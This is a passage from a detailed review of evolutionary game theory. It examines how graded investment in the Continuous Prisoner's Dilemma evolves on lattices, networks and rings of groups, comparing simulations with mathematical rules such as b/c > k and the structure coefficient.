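If the border runs diagonally, a low investor next to it has a neighbour diagonally behind the front row of high investors. That neighbour has seven high neighbours, so it earns more than any high investor that a low investor could copy across a vertical edge. High investors therefore advance across a diagonal border whenever the ratio exceeds 2.

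These are the thresholds when only two levels are present, with the last column translated into small differences in the running example:

| Pattern | Ratio of added benefit to added cost | Investment levels |
|---|---|---|
| A 2 × 2 block of high investors grows | above 8 | below 0.36 |
| A 3 × 3 block of high investors grows | above 4 | below 1.05 |
| A straight edge advances | above 4 | below 1.05 |
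| A lone low investor's block stops at nine | above 2.67 | below 1.46 |
| A diagonal edge advances | above 2 | below 1.74 |
| A straight edge does not retreat | above 1.6 | below 1.97 |

A real simulation contains all these patterns at once, along with many levels of investment. The straight edge illustrates why high investors can win at low levels of investment and why their advantage shrinks as investment rises, but it doesn't prove that the average must settle at 1.05. An example that Hauert posted on the EvoLudo site, using the same benefit and cost functions, also has a critical level of 1.05, but this is a second near-coincidence. That level comes from the rule B′ = kC′, where k is the number of neighbours, and it equals 1.05 only if k is 4. The players in the 1999 simulation had eight neighbours.

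### How investment can climb from almost nothing

If a lone high investor disappears at once, a uniform population has no obvious way to begin cooperating. Allowing graded investment doesn't remove this difficulty. A mutant who invests 0.00011 among players who invest 0.0001 has the lowest score in its neighbourhood, just as a full cooperator does among defectors. The mutant's loss is tiny, but this makes no difference because best-neighbour copying depends only on how the scores rank.

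The population in the simulation was never uniform, however. The initial players' investments varied up to 0.0001, and a few higher investors could be neighbours by chance. Near zero, the added benefit is about 11.4 times the added cost, which is enough for even a block of four to grow. Once clusters form, a mutant inside one can survive even if it would have died out in isolation.

In a 3 × 3 block of players who invest 0.6, surrounded by players who invest 0.5, the middle player scores 25.5, more than anyone around it, because all its neighbours invest 0.6. If a mutation raises its investment to 0.66, its score falls to 25.2, but its best-scoring neighbour gets only 24.4. All eight neighbours therefore copy the mutant. In the same step, the sixteen players just outside the block copy players who invest 0.6, so the block of nine now invests 0.66 and the ring around it invests 0.6.

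A mutation from 0.6 down to 0.54 would spread through the block just as easily. The middle of a cluster protects both kinds of mutant, so they fare differently only when their descendants meet other investors. At these levels the added benefit is more than six times the added cost, so a block of nine who invest slightly more than their surroundings can grow, while a block who invest slightly less cannot get past nine. Over many mutations, this difference would raise average investment. The effect weakens as investment rises, because the ratio of added benefit to added cost falls.

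A player that leads because it has good neighbours can stay ahead after a small mutation towards higher investment, but may not after a large one. The middle player could raise its investment to 0.66 because its lead over its neighbours was large enough to cover the extra cost. If it had jumped to 1, it would have scored 23.3 and its neighbours up to 25.6, so it would have copied one of them.

### What graded choice changes

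Nowak and May started with large numbers of full cooperators and measured how many remained. In the 1999 simulation, no player initially invested more than 0.0001, and investments of around 1 evolved only through a long series of small mutations. The graded version therefore offers an explanation of how cooperation could begin, as Ifti and colleagues wanted, provided the population is varied enough for clusters to form.

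The level at which cooperation settles also means something different in the two games. In Nowak and May's game, a cooperator share of 30 per cent is the proportion of players who give everything rather than nothing, whereas an average investment of 1.05 in the graded game is the average amount that players give. That amount evolves in the graded model, but in a two-strategy model the researcher sets the size of a cooperative act in advance.

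Efficient cooperation that looks stable when players have only two investment levels can break down when they have many. In the running example, the efficient investment of 2.44 gives a benefit of 7.30, which is 4.3 times its cost of 1.71. If players can invest only 0 or 2.44, efficient cooperators would advance along a straight edge against players who invest nothing. If players can also invest 2.3, efficient investors retreat from an edge with those who do, because moving from 2.3 to 2.44 adds a benefit of only 1.07 times the added cost. The comparison with zero averages the valuable first units of help with the last ones, whose benefit barely exceeds their cost. When players can invest slightly less, selection acts on those last units alone.

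The valuable first units survive, however, so grading helps cooperation at the bottom of the range and hurts it at the top.

The share of cooperators in Nowak and May's model also fluctuates, but only because clusters collide under fixed rules. In the graded simulation, mutation keeps introducing new investment levels. Lone low investors keep appearing and briefly prosper, even at investment levels where blocks of them cannot grow, so the average never fully settles.

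### Timing, mutation and chance

In 1993, Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance objected that Nowak and May's result depended on updating all cells at once. When they updated one randomly chosen cell at a time, defectors took over completely. Nowak and Sigmund reply that this happens only for a limited part of the payoff range, and that cooperators persist with either kind of updating in substantial other parts.

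In the running example, the graded result also holds when players update at different times. Ifti and colleagues gave each player random, independent waiting times between updates. At each update, the player played its neighbours, compared scores and revised its investment. The average investment settled after roughly 2,000 to 3,000 generations, at about the same level as in the original simulation.

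The long-run average investment was about the same in a run where 5 per cent of updates produced a mutation with a width of 10 per cent and in another where 0.5 per cent produced one with a width of 1 per cent. With the more frequent and larger mutations, the population reached this average sooner and fluctuated more afterwards. Mutation alone is therefore unlikely to be holding investment up against selection, since much rarer and smaller mutations would then have produced a lower average.

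The copying rule is a more serious limitation, because copying the best neighbour turns any lead, however small, into certain success. Nowak and Sigmund describe a family of rules in which a player's chance of taking over a cell is proportional to its score raised to a power m. A very large m gives best-neighbour copying, and m = 1 makes the chance proportional to the score. At m = 1, cooperators can withstand only a rather small range of temptations, because members of a cooperative cluster can no longer pass on their advantage efficiently.

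Hauert (2002), in *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games*, found the same tendency in simulations on a 51 × 51 grid. Under best-neighbour copying with four neighbours, lattice structure supports cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma roughly where the corners of a small cluster of cooperators can grow. In a donation game, this requires a benefit more than four times the cost. The range of payoffs that supported cooperation shrank as copying became more random, and cooperators could hardly persist when players copied in proportion to scores.

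Noise could matter even more in the graded game, because players at an edge may differ so little. With investments of 0 and 1, a high investor at a straight edge scores 19.7 and the low investor opposite scores 15.2, a lead of 30 per cent. With investments of 0.9 and 1, the lead is less than 0.2 per cent. Best-neighbour copying favours the higher scorer equally in both cases, but a rule that picked between these two players in proportion to their scores would pick each almost equally often in the second case. Small steps might still add up over many generations, but a simulation with best-neighbour copying cannot show whether they would.

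### One pair of functions

The 1999 result also depends on the benefit and cost functions, and the straight-edge condition roughly shows how. If both functions are linear, the condition predicts that high investors advance along a straight edge at every investment level or at none, so there is no intermediate level where investment settles. An intermediate resting level requires a benefit that levels off or a cost that rises ever more steeply.

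Changing the numbers can also affect the outcome, even if the shape stays the same. If each unit of investment cost 2.1 instead of 0.7, two players would still do best by investing 1.34 each. But even the first small investment would add a benefit of only 3.8 times its cost, and straight edges would not advance at any level. In the running example this ratio starts at 11.4, which favours cooperation.

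The figure of 43 per cent of the efficient level is not general either. With a linear benefit bI and a quadratic cost cI², small steps satisfy the straight-edge condition only up to b/(8c), which is a quarter of the efficient level. Investment at that level would yield 44 per cent of the efficient payoff, compared with 80 per cent in the running example. These figures extend an illustration and simulations would need to confirm them, but they suggest how much the outcome could vary between functions that are equally plausible in biology.

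An average investment of 1.05 could mean that most players invest close to that amount or that high and low investors coexist. Doebeli and Hauert cite a 2000 study by Jacob Koella in which a spatial version of the game produced two distinct groups of high and low investors when the distances over which players interacted and dispersed evolved along with their investments.

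## Simulations that change the neighbourhood, the network or the level of selection

In the 1999 simulation, a player's eight neighbours were both its partners and its role models. Ifti, Killingback and Doebeli changed the size of that neighbourhood, let a player's partners differ from its role models, and replaced the grid with networks. They kept best-neighbour copying and the benefit and cost functions of the running example, so any change in investment comes from who plays with whom and who copies whom.

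### Wider neighbourhoods

A neighbourhood of radius 1 contains the eight surrounding cells. Each larger radius adds another ring, so radius 2 contains 24 neighbours. Ifti and colleagues averaged 500 runs for each radius on the 70 × 70 grid, with players learning from everyone they played against.

| Radius | Neighbours | Average investment | Payoff as share of the efficient payoff | A straight edge advances below |
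|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1.05 | 80% | 1.05 |
| 2 | 24 | close to 1.05 | about 80% | 1.46 |
| 3 | 48 | 0.85 | 71% | 1.56 |
| 4 | 80 | 0.6 | 57% | 1.61 |
| 5 | 120 | 0.04 | 5% | 1.64 |

The investment averages come from the simulations, and the last two columns are calculated from the functions in the running example. At radius 5, investment fell to about 0.04 even though initial investments were relatively large, and fluctuations occasionally reduced it to zero. Ifti and colleagues conclude that such a population behaves as if it were well-mixed, although each player meets only 2.4 per cent of the others.

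They attribute the decline to what happens at the edges of clusters. A player near an edge meets more outsiders when its neighbourhood is wide, and players tend to copy outsiders who give little and receive a lot.

The straight-edge calculation does not support this explanation. At radius r, a low investor at the edge can copy high investors up to r − 1 columns behind the front, and the rearmost of these have only one column of low investors among their neighbours. The low investor copies them if the ratio of added benefit to added cost exceeds 4r/(2r − 1). This threshold is 4 at radius 1 and falls towards 2 as the radius grows, so straight edges should advance more easily in wide neighbourhoods, but simulated investment falls as neighbourhoods widen. The match between the straight-edge level and the simulated average at radius 1 therefore looks like a coincidence, and the decline probably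 starts away from long, straight borders.

Mutants are a more likely source. In a uniform population, all the neighbours of a lone low investor copy it, eight players at radius 1 and 120 at radius 5. Roughly half of the 49 or so mutants in each generation invest less than before. If each of these converted its whole neighbourhood, they would take over about 220 cells at radius 1, but nearly 3,000 of the 4,900 cells at radius 5. Staggered updating would reduce this spread, because a low investor's score drops as its neighbours copy it. High investors also need larger clusters as the radius grows. The smallest square block whose middle player meets only high investors has nine players at radius 1 and 121 at radius 5.

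If this is right, the critical radius should depend on the mutation rate. Ifti and colleagues found that mutation barely affected average investment, but they made that comparison only at radius 1, so it doesn't test this prediction.

The size of the grid did not affect the critical radius, although Killingback and colleagues had expected it to. Larger grids gave similar averages with smaller fluctuations, and the results held when opposite edges of the grid were not joined. On a 30 × 30 grid at radius 4, however, the fluctuations were about as large as the average, and investment dropped to zero in many runs. A small population can therefore lose cooperation by chance under conditions that would sustain it in a larger one.

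### When partners are not role models

Ifti and colleagues next gave the interaction and learning neighbourhoods different radii. A difference of 1 was enough to end cooperation, whichever neighbourhood was larger.

Fractional radii made it possible to test smaller differences between the interaction and learning radii. A player with a learning radius of 1.4 always compares itself with its eight nearest neighbours, and includes each cell of the next ring with probability 0.4, or 0.16 for the four corner cells. When the interaction radius was 2, cooperation survived at learning radii of 1.8 and 2.2, with the same average investment at both. Investment was very small at a learning radius of 1.5 and zero at 1.4. In general, cooperation broke down once the two radii differed by about 0.5.

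This mismatch is surprisingly small. At a learning radius of 1.4, players compare themselves with an average of about 13 of their 24 partners, and with nobody else. Ifti and colleagues suggest that both too little and too much information favour defection. Players who learn from a wider area than they play in see distant low investors doing well, while those who play in a wider area than they learn from are exploited by too many low investors.

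The straight-edge condition supports only half of this account. With an interaction radius of 2, reducing the learning radius from 2 to 1 raises the required ratio from 2.67 to 6, because the sheltered high investors behind the front are then beyond the learning radius. But with an interaction radius of 1, raising the learning radius from 1 to 2 lowers the required ratio from 4 to 1.6, which should favour cooperation. It is unclear why cooperation collapses in this case too.

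The mismatch may also correct itself. In another set of runs, each player had its own interaction and learning radii, which started at random values between 1 and 4, mutated, and were copied along with its investment. By the end, the two radii had moved closer together, and average investment was almost as high as in the 1999 simulation, though it fluctuated more. The outcome was similar whether or not players could copy someone whose own learning neighbourhood was too small to include them. Copying makes players more alike in any case, so the similarity between each player's two radii is more informative than the narrower spread of radii across players.

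Later work on the two-strategy game supports some of these findings and contradicts others. Ohtsuki, Pacheco and Nowak (2007), in *Evolutionary graph theory*, gave each player h partners and g role models, with l neighbours in both sets. Under death-birth updating, where a random player dies and its role models compete for the place according to payoff, selection favours cooperation if

b/c > hg/l.

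The rule assumes weak selection and a large population. Cooperation does best when a player's partners and role models are the same players, and selection never favours it when the two groups do not overlap. If a player's eight partners are also its only role models, the benefit must exceed eight times the cost for selection to favour cooperation. Adding 16 strangers as role models raises the threshold to 24 times the cost, so learning too widely hinders cooperation, as in the graded simulations.

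Learning from only some of one's partners does no harm under this rule. If all of a player's role models are also its partners, then l = g and the threshold is h. Zhao, Zhou and Li (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with temporal information*, confirmed this on a lattice with eight partners per player. The threshold was 20.44 and did not change when they cut everyone's role models to six or four. It fell only when some players had more role models than others. When copying is proportional to payoff, a smaller set of role models leaves the threshold unchanged as long as it is equally representative. Best-neighbour copying, by contrast, depends on the single highest score in view, so it matters a great deal which neighbours a player can see.

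Comparison with the rule of Ohtsuki and colleagues also shows how strongly best-neighbour copying favours investors. At radius 2, the rule requires a benefit-to-cost ratio above 24 even with matching neighbourhoods. The ratio in the running example never exceeds 11.4, so under the rule investment would not rise. With best-neighbour copying, investment in the simulations of Ifti and colleagues reached about 1.05 with 24 neighbours and 0.6 with 80.

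Wu and Wang (2007), in *Cooperation enhanced by the difference between interaction and learning neighborhoods*, found that cooperation can increase when the neighbours players learn from differ from those they play with. Each player had four partners on a 200 × 200 grid, compared its score with that of one random role model at a time, and usually copied the role model if that score was higher. Cooperation improved most when players could learn from eight neighbours instead of four. If the cost of cooperating was low enough, cooperators eliminated defectors. When players could learn from the entire population, cooperators died out under staggered updating, and survived under simultaneous updating only if the cost was very low.

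Wu and Wang contrast this with the collapse in the graded game and point out that their players had only two strategies. But their model also has fewer partners, a noisier copying rule and no mutation, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of graded choice. The ratio of benefit to cost also differs a lot. In an example where some players had many more role models than others, cooperators predominated when the benefit was 84 times the cost, and defectors when it was 37 times. No step in the running example has a ratio close to either.

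### Random networks and social networks

Killingback and colleagues had suggested that clustering sustains investment. Clusters of high investors can form on a grid partly because a player's neighbours are often neighbours of each other. When each player on the grid has eight neighbours, 43 per cent of the pairs among those eight are linked. Ifti and colleagues tested the idea by comparing two kinds of network that differ sharply in how often a player's neighbours are linked.

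In their random networks, every pair of players had the same chance of a link, so two neighbours of one player were no more likely to be linked than any other pair. Their social networks came from an algorithm by Jörn Davidsen, Holger Ebel and Stefan Bornholdt, which imitates how people meet through common acquaintances. At each step, a random individual introduces two of its acquaintances to each other. With a small probability, a random individual then leaves, and a newcomer with one random acquaintance takes its place. More links accumulate when individuals leave less often.

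Players interacted with all their network neighbours and copied the best of them. As the number of links rose, average investment declined gradually to zero in both random and social networks. With 6,000 players, the random network lost cooperation when about 0.3 per cent of all possible links existed, an average of 18 neighbours per player. The social network lost it at about 2.5 per cent, an average of 150 neighbours. Across networks of different sizes, cooperation disappeared at averages of about 20 and 150 neighbours respectively.

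Ifti and colleagues call this a very strong argument that clustering is the key mechanism. The difference is large, but the networks also differ in how much the number of neighbours varies between players. Most players in a random network have close to the average number. In the social networks the numbers vary widely, so with an average of 150, many players have far fewer neighbours and a few have far more.

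Variation in the number of neighbours could support cooperation by itself. Players add up their payoffs, so one with many neighbours tends to score highly and be copied. Its score rises further if its neighbours copy a high investment, but falls if they copy a low one. Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco found in 2005 that very uneven networks can strongly favour cooperation in the two-strategy game.

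The grid results help separate the two explanations. Every player on the grid has the same number of neighbours, yet investment still reached 0.6 when each had 80 neighbours, four times the critical number in a random network. So cooperation can withstand high connectivity without uneven numbers of neighbours. Grids and social networks are both clustered, which favours the explanation Killingback and colleagues proposed. A more direct test would swap links so that each player kept the same number of neighbours but the triangles disappeared.

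Mathematicians have been slow to settle this question. In *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026) explain that pair approximation, the most widely used approximation, tracks only pairs of neighbours and assumes that networks contain no triangles, so it cannot detect an effect of clustering. They note that clustering does affect exact results for public goods games, in which several players contribute to a shared pot. However, exact methods usually assume very weak selection, which is far from best-neighbour copying.

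### Groups that play against groups

Ispolatov and colleagues kept spatial structure but moved it up a level. Their individuals live in groups of about 100 and interact at random within them, so selection lowers investment in every group. A thousand groups form a ring, and each plays the same game against the two groups next to it. A group's investment is the average investment of its members, x̄. If the neighbouring groups invest x̄₁ and x̄₂, the group's payoff is

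B(x̄₁ + x̄₂)/2 − Cx̄,

where B and C are now constants, 2.5 and 1 in the baseline version. A group therefore also does best by investing nothing, whatever its neighbours do. In most earlier models of group selection, cooperative groups had an advantage that could offset the losses of cooperators within them. Here selection opposes investment at both levels.

Groups also reproduce and die. One group splits at random into two, one of which keeps the original place while the other replaces a neighbouring group. Every update has one step that involves all the groups and one that involves only two neighbours. Payoffs may influence either step.

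| Step among all groups | Step between two neighbours | Outcome for cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| A group splits, more often if it scores well | It replaces a random neighbour | Lost |
| A group splits, at random or more often if it scores well | It replaces its lower-scoring neighbour | Can persist |
| A group dies, more often if it scores badly | A random neighbour replaces it | Lost |
| A group dies, at random or more often if it scores badly | Its higher-scoring neighbour replaces it | Can persist |

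When a splitting group replaced a random neighbour, cooperation vanished even after Ispolatov and colleagues switched off selection within groups. It vanished faster the more strongly they favoured high-scoring groups for splitting.

To see why, suppose every group to the left of a border invests 1 and every group to the right invests nothing. With the baseline values, the payoffs are 1.5 well inside the cooperative region, 0.25 for the cooperative group at the border, 1.25 for the selfish group at the border, and 0 further to the right. Groups well inside the cooperative region have the highest payoff and split most often, but they only replace other cooperative groups. The border moves only when one of the two groups beside it splits and replaces the other. Both have one cooperative neighbour and one selfish neighbour, so they receive the same benefit. The selfish group invests nothing,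 so it has the higher payoff and splits more often, and the selfish region expands. Raising B would not reverse this, because it would add the same amount to both payoffs.

If the splitting group replaces its lower-scoring neighbour, the border can only move to the right. When the cooperative group at the border splits, its neighbours score 1.5 and 1.25, so it replaces the selfish one. When the selfish group at the border splits, its neighbours score 0.25 and 0, so it replaces another selfish group. This works whenever B is more than twice C, even if the splitting group is chosen at random. The high payoffs inside the cooperative region now protect the groups there from replacement. The border moves in the same way if a random group dies and its higher-scoring neighbour replaces it.

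### The cancellation effect

Biologists call the failure under random replacement the cancellation effect, which was already known from models of individuals. Under birth-death updating, a player's chance of reproducing depends on its payoff, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. Cooperators tend to live beside cooperators, so the extra offspring they gain from each other's help mostly replace other cooperators. Ohtsuki and colleagues found that selection never favours cooperation under this rule in the two-strategy game, however large the benefit.

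Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, mixed the two update rules because births and deaths do not strictly alternate in nature. They used death-birth updating in some steps and birth-death updating in the rest. With weak selection, a high enough benefit allowed selection to favour cooperation in any mixture, and only pure birth-death updating ruled it out. The cancellation still raised the required benefit when most steps were birth-death.

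Competition between neighbours can also hurt cooperation between groups. The intuition in *Super-additive cooperation* (2024) is that a cooperative group may defeat a selfish one and replace it with a cooperative descendant. If parent and descendant then compete with each other, neither has an advantage. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2020), in *The cancellation effect at the group level*, measured the effect in groups on a ring, where cooperators reproduce less than defectors within a group but help their group to reproduce. When there are many groups and selection is weak, cooperation spreads if

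b/c > (p/q)(1 − r₀) / [n(r₀ − r₁)].

Here n is the group size, p and q are the probabilities that the next event is the reproduction of an individual or of a group, r₀ is the relatedness of individuals in the same group, and r₁ is their relatedness to individuals in a neighbouring group. If groups compete with all others equally, the formula does not include r₁. With r₀ = 0.5 and r₁ = 0.4, local competition would make the threshold five times as high. Relatedness also depends on how groups compete, but Akdeniz and van Veelen proved that the threshold is always higher under local competition when there are more than three groups.

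This seems to contradict the model of Ispolatov and colleagues, in which cooperation needs local competition to survive. The models differ in who benefits from a cooperative group. In the ring of Akdeniz and van Veelen, a group benefits from its own cooperators and can do well anywhere, so having similar neighbours only makes competition tougher. In the continuous game between groups, a group benefits only from its neighbours' investments. Without spatial structure, cooperative groups would not receive more help than selfish ones.

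### How much cooperation the groups sustain

Cooperation did not require selection among all the groups. When a group died and its best neighbour replaced it, cooperation was highest if the dying group was chosen at random rather than for its low score. When a group split and replaced its worst neighbour, some preference for splitting high-scoring groups raised cooperation if selection within groups was relatively strong and splitting produced little variation, but too strong a preference lowered it again.

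Variation within a group matters because a group of similar members splits into two similar halves, which leaves little difference between groups for selection to act on. Cooperation rose when Ispolatov and colleagues made splits more uneven than they would be if each member were assigned to either half at random with equal probability.

They also placed groups on a 50 × 50 grid with four neighbours each. The splitting group replaced its worst neighbour, the benefit constant was 4.5 instead of 2.5, and splits were five times as variable as coin tosses would make them. Average investment was 0.59 with a within-group selection strength of 0.002, and 0.51 with a strength of 0.004. The decline is modest, and the evidence is limited to one average for each setting, with a higher benefit than on the ring.

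The average of 0.59 here is not comparable with the 1.05 of the 1999 simulation, because the groups' game has linear functions and a ceiling of 1. Average investment stays below that ceiling because selection within groups lowers it. The simulations on the ring also started with an average of about 0.5, so they are evidence that selection between groups can maintain investment, but they do not show it growing from almost nothing.

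### What is robust in the 1999 result

Investment still rises to an intermediate level with staggered updating, larger grids, different mutation sizes, neighbourhoods of up to 80 players, or irregular networks in place of the original grid. The level changes with the neighbourhood radius, though, and the one simple calculation that reproduced it at radius 1 fails at every larger radius.

The result depends much more on how players or groups replace each other. Best-neighbour copying is a strong form of the local selection that rescues cooperation between groups. Ispolatov and colleagues likewise always let the better or worse of two neighbours determine the local step, however small the difference in payoff. Like the 1999 simulation, their simulations therefore do not show whether investment would persist if local comparisons were noisy.

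The harm from mismatched neighbourhoods is harder to generalise. Overlap between partners and role models helps under both best-neighbour copying and death-birth updating, but the sharp limit of half a radius comes from one pair of benefit and cost functions and one copying rule. In the two-strategy game, having fewer role models can be harmless and having more can be an advantage.

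## Mathematical analysis when only neighbours meet

Best-neighbour copying is hard to analyse because even a tiny lead in payoff decides who is copied, so most of what we know about it comes from simulations. Death-birth updating is easier to analyse because a player's chance of filling an empty place rises smoothly with its payoff. For graded investment, the analysis gives a formula for the level of investment at which a population settles.

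### One more neighbour who invests

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, studied the two-strategy game on networks where every player has k neighbours. If selection is weak and the population is large, death-birth updating favours cooperation when

b/c > k.

To see where the k comes from, suppose a player has died, and a cooperator and a defector next to the empty place compete for it. The dead player treated both alike, so only their other k − 1 neighbours can give one of them an advantage. Offspring settle next to their parents, so cooperators tend to live beside cooperators. Under weak selection, the cooperator has on average exactly one more cooperating neighbour than the defector. It therefore receives b one more time than the defector does, but loses c in each of its k games.

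The same count works for graded investment. A mutant who invests y among residents who invest x has one more neighbour who invests y than its rival does, and it pays the difference in cost k times. It has the advantage if

B(y) − B(x) > k[C(y) − C(x)].

For a very small increase in investment, this becomes B′(x) > kC′(x). Investment rises as long as the marginal benefit is more than k times the marginal cost.

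With eight neighbours, the required ratio is therefore 8. At a straight edge under best-neighbour copying, the required ratio is 4, because a high investor there has two extra high neighbours instead of one.

### The structure coefficient

In 2009 Corina Tarnita and colleagues found a condition that covers many kinds of population and update rule at once. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, explain that under weak selection, cooperators are more abundant than defectors in the long run if

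σR + S > T + σP.

The structure coefficient σ depends on who meets whom, the update rule, the population size and the mutation rate, but not on the payoffs. In a large well-mixed population, σ is 1. If σ is greater than 1, the payoffs that players earn against their own type (R and P) matter more than those they earn against the other type.

To apply this to graded investment, let cooperators invest H and defectors invest a smaller amount, L. Inserting the four payoffs gives

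σ[B(H) − C(H)] + [B(L) − C(H)] > [B(H) − C(L)] + σ[B(L) − C(L)],

which simplifies to

(σ − 1)[B(H) − B(L)] > (σ + 1)[C(H) − C(L)].

When H is only slightly above L, this condition becomes (σ − 1)B′(x) > (σ + 1)C′(x). For death-birth updating on a large network where everyone has k neighbours, σ = (k + 1)/(k − 1). Then σ − 1 = 2/(k − 1) and σ + 1 = 2k/(k − 1), so the condition is again B′(x) > kC′(x).

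σ reflects the cancellation effect as well as how strongly investors cluster, so Allen, Nowak and Dieckmann (2013), in *Adaptive Dynamics with Interaction Structure*, warn against reading it as a measure of clustering. On a regular network, birth-death and death-birth updating produce the same clustering but different values of σ, because of the cancellation effect. Under birth-death updating, σ is (N − 2)/N in a population of N players, the same as in a well-mixed population.

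Small populations also have a lower σ. Allen and colleagues list the value for networks that look the same from every player's position, such as a grid whose opposite edges join. From it we can calculate that the required ratio rises from k to

k(N − 2)/(N − 2k).

The required ratio is 5.4 on a 5 × 5 grid with four neighbours and 8.02 on a 70 × 70 grid with eight, so the correction is negligible for most simulations. This correction would explain why Zhao and colleagues obtained a threshold of 20.44 with eight partners, since the formula gives this value for a lattice of 25 players.

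Networks in which some players have many more neighbours than others are harder to summarise. Nowak and colleagues report simulations in which the average number of neighbours could replace k, provided the numbers did not vary too much. In a star, where one central player is every other player's only neighbour, the average is just under 2, but σ is 1 and selection never favours investing. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) allows links of different strengths, but requires every player's links to have the same total strength. For these networks it replaces k with an "effective degree", a measure of how many neighbours a player effectively has.

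The number of neighbours a player interacts with may be smaller than the number it has on the lattice. In *Temporal assortment of cooperators in the spatial prisoner’s dilemma*, players with four lattice neighbours each also occupied different time slots. Cooperators often took over even though the benefit was no more than four times the cost. This is consistent with the two-strategy rule, because players shared a time slot with fewer than four neighbours on average.

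### From one contest to a long-run path

Tarnita's condition compares two strategies. Allen and colleagues turned it into an equation for how a continuous trait evolves when mutations are small and rare. For the Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma, they found that investment changes at a rate proportional to

−C′(x) + [(σ − 1)/(σ + 1)] B′(x).

In a large well-mixed population, the second term vanishes and the benefit function cancels out, leaving a selection gradient of −C′(x). On a network with k neighbours per individual and death-birth updating, the fraction equals 1/k, so the benefit function affects the gradient with a weight of 1/k.

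The population's structure and update rule affect the path only through σ and an effective population size, which measures how reliably advantageous mutations take over. The effective population size changes the speed of evolution but not its direction. Neither number depends on the game, so a modeller can calculate them once and use them with any benefit and cost functions.

The theory is more complete for graded investment than for two fixed strategies. With two fixed strategies, σ determines which one is more likely to replace the other, but not how likely either replacement is, and the result requires weak selection. With graded investment and small mutations, σ and the effective population size determine the expected path of evolution. Allen and colleagues need no separate assumption of weak selection, because a mutant that invests almost the same amount as the residents earns almost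 the same payoff, which makes selection between them weak.

A population stops evolving at the investment level x where the ratio of marginal benefit to marginal cost, B′(x)/C′(x), equals (σ + 1)/(σ − 1). This level is stable if the ratio falls as investment rises. If the ratio rises, the level is a threshold that populations on either side move away from.

One example has both a level that investment evolves towards and a level that it evolves away from. It uses the functions B(x) = 4x + 4x² and C(x) = x + x⁵/5, so each unit of investment adds more benefit than the last, but the cost eventually rises steeply. The marginal benefit starts at four times the marginal cost, reaches 7.8 times at an investment of about 0.63, and then declines relative to the cost. On a large network with death-birth updating, no investment would persist with eight or more neighbours. With three neighbours, investment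 would rise from nothing to about 1.4. With six, a population that starts above 0.25 would settle at 1, but one that starts below 0.25 would lose its investment, so cooperation could not evolve from nothing by small steps.

### When graded investment stops partway

If the benefit and cost functions are linear, B′(x)/C′(x) equals b/c at every level of investment. Investment then rises to its maximum if b/c exceeds k and falls to zero if it does not, just as cooperators or defectors prevail in the two-strategy game.

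In the running example the benefit levels off, so investment can stop partway. Setting 8e^(−x) equal to 0.7k gives

x* = ln(8/(0.7k)).

The table compares this level with the outcome when players can invest only 0 or 1. In that two-strategy game, the added benefit is 7.2 times the added cost, so selection favours cooperators if each player has seven neighbours or fewer.

| Neighbours | Graded investment settles at | Share of efficient payoff | Favoured level if only 0 and 1 are possible | Share of efficient payoff |
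|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.34 | 89% | 1 | 78% |
| 4 | 1.05 | 80% | 1 | 78% |
| 6 | 0.64 | 60% | 1 | 78% |
| 8 | 0.36 | 38% | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.04 | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 12 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whether graded investment helps players therefore depends on how many neighbours they have. With six neighbours, players who can only give everything or nothing end up better off, because they cannot undercut each other slightly. With eight, raising investment from 0 to 1 is no longer advantageous, but raising it from 0 to one third still is, and only players with graded investment can make that smaller increase.

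Under weak selection, a population evolves towards the investment I that maximises B(I) − kC(I), where k is the number of neighbours each individual has. A pair would do best by maximising B(I) − C(I), so the efficient level corresponds to k = 1. With more neighbours, the cost has more weight, so investment settles at a lower level.

Death-birth updating also lets cooperation begin in a uniform population. Under best-neighbour copying, a lone high investor always disappears in the next step. Under death-birth updating, neighbours compete by chance, so a mutant who invests slightly more than the others survives almost as often as one who invests the same, and some of its descendants form clusters. With eleven neighbours or fewer, such a mutant is slightly more likely than a neutral one to take over a large population, even when everyone else invests nothing.

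High and low investors still cannot coexist under weak selection, because whichever of two investment levels has the higher B(I) − kC(I) wins whether it is rare or common. To find out whether neighbours can split into two groups, we need a calculation that also works under stronger selection.

### Following pairs of neighbours

A complete description of a lattice would have to record the investment of every player. Pair approximation keeps only the frequencies of single players and of neighbouring pairs. Hauert and Doebeli (2021), in *Spatial social dilemmas promote diversity*, used it to calculate the invasion fitness of a rare mutant in a structured population. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of continuous public goods games in structured populations*, later extended the method to groups and wrote out the steps:

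1. Keep track of the mutants' share of the population and of q, the probability that a mutant's neighbour is also a mutant.
2. Use q to estimate the payoffs of the players who compete for an empty place. Then calculate how often a mutant replaces a resident and how often a resident replaces a mutant.
3. Find the value at which q settles. While mutants are rare, q changes much faster than their share of the population, so it has time to settle first.
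4. Insert this value into the mutants' growth rate to obtain their invasion fitness, and take its slope at the residents' investment.

For a mutant almost identical to the residents, q settles at 1/(k − 1). With four neighbours, a third of the players next to a mutant are therefore mutants, however rare mutants are in the whole population. A mutant that competes for an empty place has k − 1 other neighbours, so on average one of them is a mutant. The rule b/c > k comes from this extra investing neighbour.

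Because pair approximation leaves out triangles and other short loops, simulations have to check its predictions.

### Strong selection keeps high investors beyond the threshold

Hauert and Doebeli first considered linear functions, B(x) = x and C(x) = rx, where r is the cost of an investment as a fraction of its benefit. Pair approximation predicts that investment rises to its maximum if r is below 1/k and disappears if r is above it. *Interactive simulations complementing Spatial social dilemmas promote diversity*, Hauert's online companion to the paper, reports simulations that tested this prediction on 100 × 100 lattices with k = 4 neighbours, where the threshold is 0.25. The selection strength w was 1, 10 or 100.

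In well-mixed populations of 10,000 players, investment stayed close to zero at every cost and every selection strength. On the lattice, the results for w = 10 followed the prediction closely. With w = 1, investment rose when the cost was low but did not reach the maximum, probably because a player at the maximum can only mutate downwards and weak selection removes these mutants slowly.

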